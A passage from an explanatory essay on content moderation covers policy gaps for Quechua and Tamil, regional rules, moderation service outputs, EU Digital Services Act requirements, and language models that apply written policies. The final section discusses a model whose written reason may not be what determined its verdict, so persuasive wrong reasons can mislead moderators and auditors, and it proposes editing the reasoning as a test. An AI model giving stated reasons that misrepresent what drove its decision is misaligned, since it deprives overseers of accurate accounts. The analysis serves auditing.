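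Sometimes moderators understood a post but had no rule against it. Former Quechua moderators worked with policies translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left harmful posts up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalents, so there was no clear violation. Tamil users reported that platforms ignored harassment based on caste, which the American policies didn't list as a protected characteristic. Highlighting the right word wouldn't help in these cases, because the cultural knowledge was missing from the policy rather than from the moderator.

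Moderators also have difficulty with rules that vary by region. TikTok let Kenyan creators post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but prohibited the same videos from Tanzania. Moderators often forgot which interpretation applied to which region. Showing them the relevant rule would probably help, although it saved no time for Snapchat's moderators, who already knew their rules.

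Elswah and colleagues recommend judging moderators by accuracy rather than volume, hiring people who know the different dialects, and giving moderators a direct line to the staff who write policies. They also recommend longer training, since moderators found the usual two weeks too short. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, already assigns moderators to posts in their native language and follows each country's norms. The researchers doubt whether this approach would work on a much larger platform.

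Explanations also can't help with posts that moderators never see. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a queue in which moderators first reviewed tweets that combined a high hate score with high early engagement. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce people's exposure to hate in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable reduction. Poorer classification is one likely reason, though the number of tweets may also matter. Across languages, moderators who reviewed only the top 3.2 percent of tweets by score would miss about half of the hateful ones. Hateful tweets were about 30 times rarer among the remaining tweets.

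### What moderation services return

Outsiders cannot easily find out what professional moderators see on their screens. Elswah and colleagues describe a culture of secrecy in which companies discourage most people in the industry from talking to researchers. In public descriptions of its process, Meta mentions written policies and, for some reclaimed words, extra context, but outside researchers have had little opportunity to check such company accounts against what moderators see.

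It is easier to check what vendors' software returns to the businesses that use it. In 2025, OpenAI's moderation service returned a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, such as hate or harassment. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returned a severity level for each category and any matches with the customer's own list of banned terms. Perspective could score individual sentences in a comment, but not individual words.

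These outputs are closer to policy labels than to highlights. A forum that wanted word scores would have to calculate them itself by deleting words and calling the service again, as the audit of commercial services did with SHAP. Matches with a list of banned terms are an exception, because the marked word is exactly what triggered the match. Even a correct highlight may explain little, though, since the software would mark a banned word the same way in an insult and in a complaint about that insult.

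Some research tools show whole posts instead of word scores. *Enabling Informational Autonomy through Explanation of Content Moderation* describes an interface for social media users who want to see how hate speech detection works. They can enter a message, see how a neural network classifies it and read similar messages as an explanation. This could help users notice that the classifier treats a joke like a threat, but they would still have to work out what the messages have in common.

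### Whether weighted words would satisfy European law

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must generally send the author a statement of reasons. If the author of the chilli comment received only a list with "dogs" at 0.37 and "bark" at 0.12, they would have an explanation of the classifier's output but not of the service's decision.

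| What Article 17 requires | What the list provides |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post | Words that moved a score |
| Any use of automated means to detect the post or make the decision | A hint that a classifier was involved, but not whether it made the decision |
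| The legal or contractual ground, and why the post breaches it | Nothing |
| How to challenge the decision | Nothing |

The list alone clearly fails, but it could form part of an adequate statement, because Article 17 also requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. In a long post, marking the offending passage would be more specific than naming a rule about hate speech. Tagged spans would be better still. If the statement identified "dogs" as a dehumanizing comparison and named the rule against such comparisons, the author could reply that the comment was about actual dogs.

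On a natural reading, "relied on" means that the platform owes the author a reason that both justifies the removal and played a part in it. If a person removed the comment for comparing people to dogs, that comparison is the reason, even if the classifier flagged the comment because of "bark". But if software removed the comment by itself, a sentence about dehumanization could justify the removal without describing what led to it. Attributions would then be better evidence of what the software used, though they wouldn't explain how the comment broke the rules.

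Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform about such decisions, free of charge. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule doesn't prevent software from making the initial decision to remove a post.

A list of weighted words could help a reviewer handling a complaint spot a crude mistake, such as a flag caused by the name of a group. It would be much less help in answering an author's argument, for example that the insult was banter between old friends, because the reviewer would need to look at the conversation to judge that.

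Platforms, except those exempt as small businesses, also have to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Each record shows the type of restriction, the ground for it and whether the platform used automation, and has a field for a written explanation, but it doesn't include the removed post. Researchers can count how often platforms report using automation, or look for explanations that repeat the same wording, but they can't tell from the database alone whether an explanation fits its post.

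Elswah and colleagues want platforms to go further than Article 17 requires and tell users whether an automated tool was trained on the language of their post. This would help users decide whether to appeal, and it might reduce some of the suspicion the researchers found. About two thirds of the Tamil-speaking users in their survey who had had content restricted thought the platform wanted to silence them.

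Users who report posts also have to give reasons, and Article 16 requires platforms to let them submit a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why a post is illegal. In the German experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, neither kind of advice improved these explanations. According to the abstract, a single suggestion can make them worse, but the results show no reliable difference between a single suggestion and no assistance.

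Two-sided advice had helped people reject wrong provisions, but it didn't make their proposed penalties more moderate either. When the assistant favoured an overly broad provision, 82 percent of people given a single suggestion and 92 percent of those given two-sided advice chose a severe measure such as removal. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that two-sided advice encouraged restraint.

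Sekwenz and colleagues suggest prompting people about elements missing from their explanations. This could also work for moderators who write statements of reasons. A tool could alert them when they have named a rule but not explained how the post breaks it. Highlighting words in the post wouldn't reveal that omission.

### When a language model applies a written policy

An ordinary abuse classifier learns what counts as abuse from thousands of labelled posts. A platform can instead give a language model its written policy with each post and have the model generate a verdict with reasons. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models built for this. A platform using such a model could add caste to its list of protected characteristics in minutes, without collecting new training data, though it would still have to test whether the model followed the change.

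Such models often generate intermediate reasoning before the verdict, which makes word attributions ambiguous. Let $x$ be the post, $p$ the policy and $r$ the reasoning. The overall probability of removal is then

$$P(\text{remove} \mid x, p) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, p)\,P(\text{remove} \mid x, p, r)$$

Suppose a model reads the post "Immigrants are parasites", generates reasoning that the post dehumanizes immigrants, and gives removal a probability of 0.98. If someone deletes "immigrants" from the post but leaves the reasoning in place, the probability might fall only to 0.97, because the reasoning still mentions immigrants. The word would get an attribution of 0.01, and most of the attribution would go to the model's own reasoning. If the model generated new reasoning for the shortened post, the probability might fall to 0.20, and the word's attribution would be 0.78.

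Both numbers are made up for illustration, but each would be a correct measurement. The smaller one measures how much the last step depended on the word, and the larger one measures how much the whole process did. A moderator would normally want the larger one, but it takes more work to calculate because a model can generate different reasoning on each run. At 50 runs per version, occlusion on a twelve-word comment would take 650 runs. Using only the smaller number could make a group's name seem irrelevant to the model's decision when the name had determined its reasoning.

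The policy is also part of the input, so its words receive attributions. Scores for individual policy words would probably confuse people, but deleting an entire rule and running the model again is a sensible test. If the verdict changes only when the rule against dehumanizing comparisons is deleted, the platform has evidence that the model relied on that rule. The test can miss a rule when two rules cover the same post, because either one may be enough to have the post removed.

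The model's written reason is easier to read than any of these numbers, but it may not be what determined the verdict. Wang and colleagues found that asking a model about stereotypes did not reveal which of its judgments were biased. Similarly, if a model's stated reason for not flagging "I really can't stand women like you" is that it is only a personal quarrel, that reason would apply equally to the same sentence about Muslims. If the model flags the sentence about Muslims, the reason can't be the full explanation.

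A moderator can still use a reason that didn't determine the verdict. They can check it against the post and the policy, and if it is correct, it supports removing the post. But a persuasive wrong reason could mislead them, as GPT-3's explanations did. An auditor looking for bias has to know what determined the verdict. So does a platform that lets the model remove posts by itself and presents the generated text as its statement of reasons.

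One way to check whether a model's verdict depends on its written reasoning is to edit the reasoning before the model gives the verdict. Suppose someone replaces "this dehumanizes immigrants" with "this is a biology student's note about parasites". If the model still chooses removal with the same probability, the reasoning had little influence on that verdict, however well it described the post. If the probability falls sharply, the verdict depended on the reasoning, but the platform still has to find out what in the post led the model to generate that reasoning.
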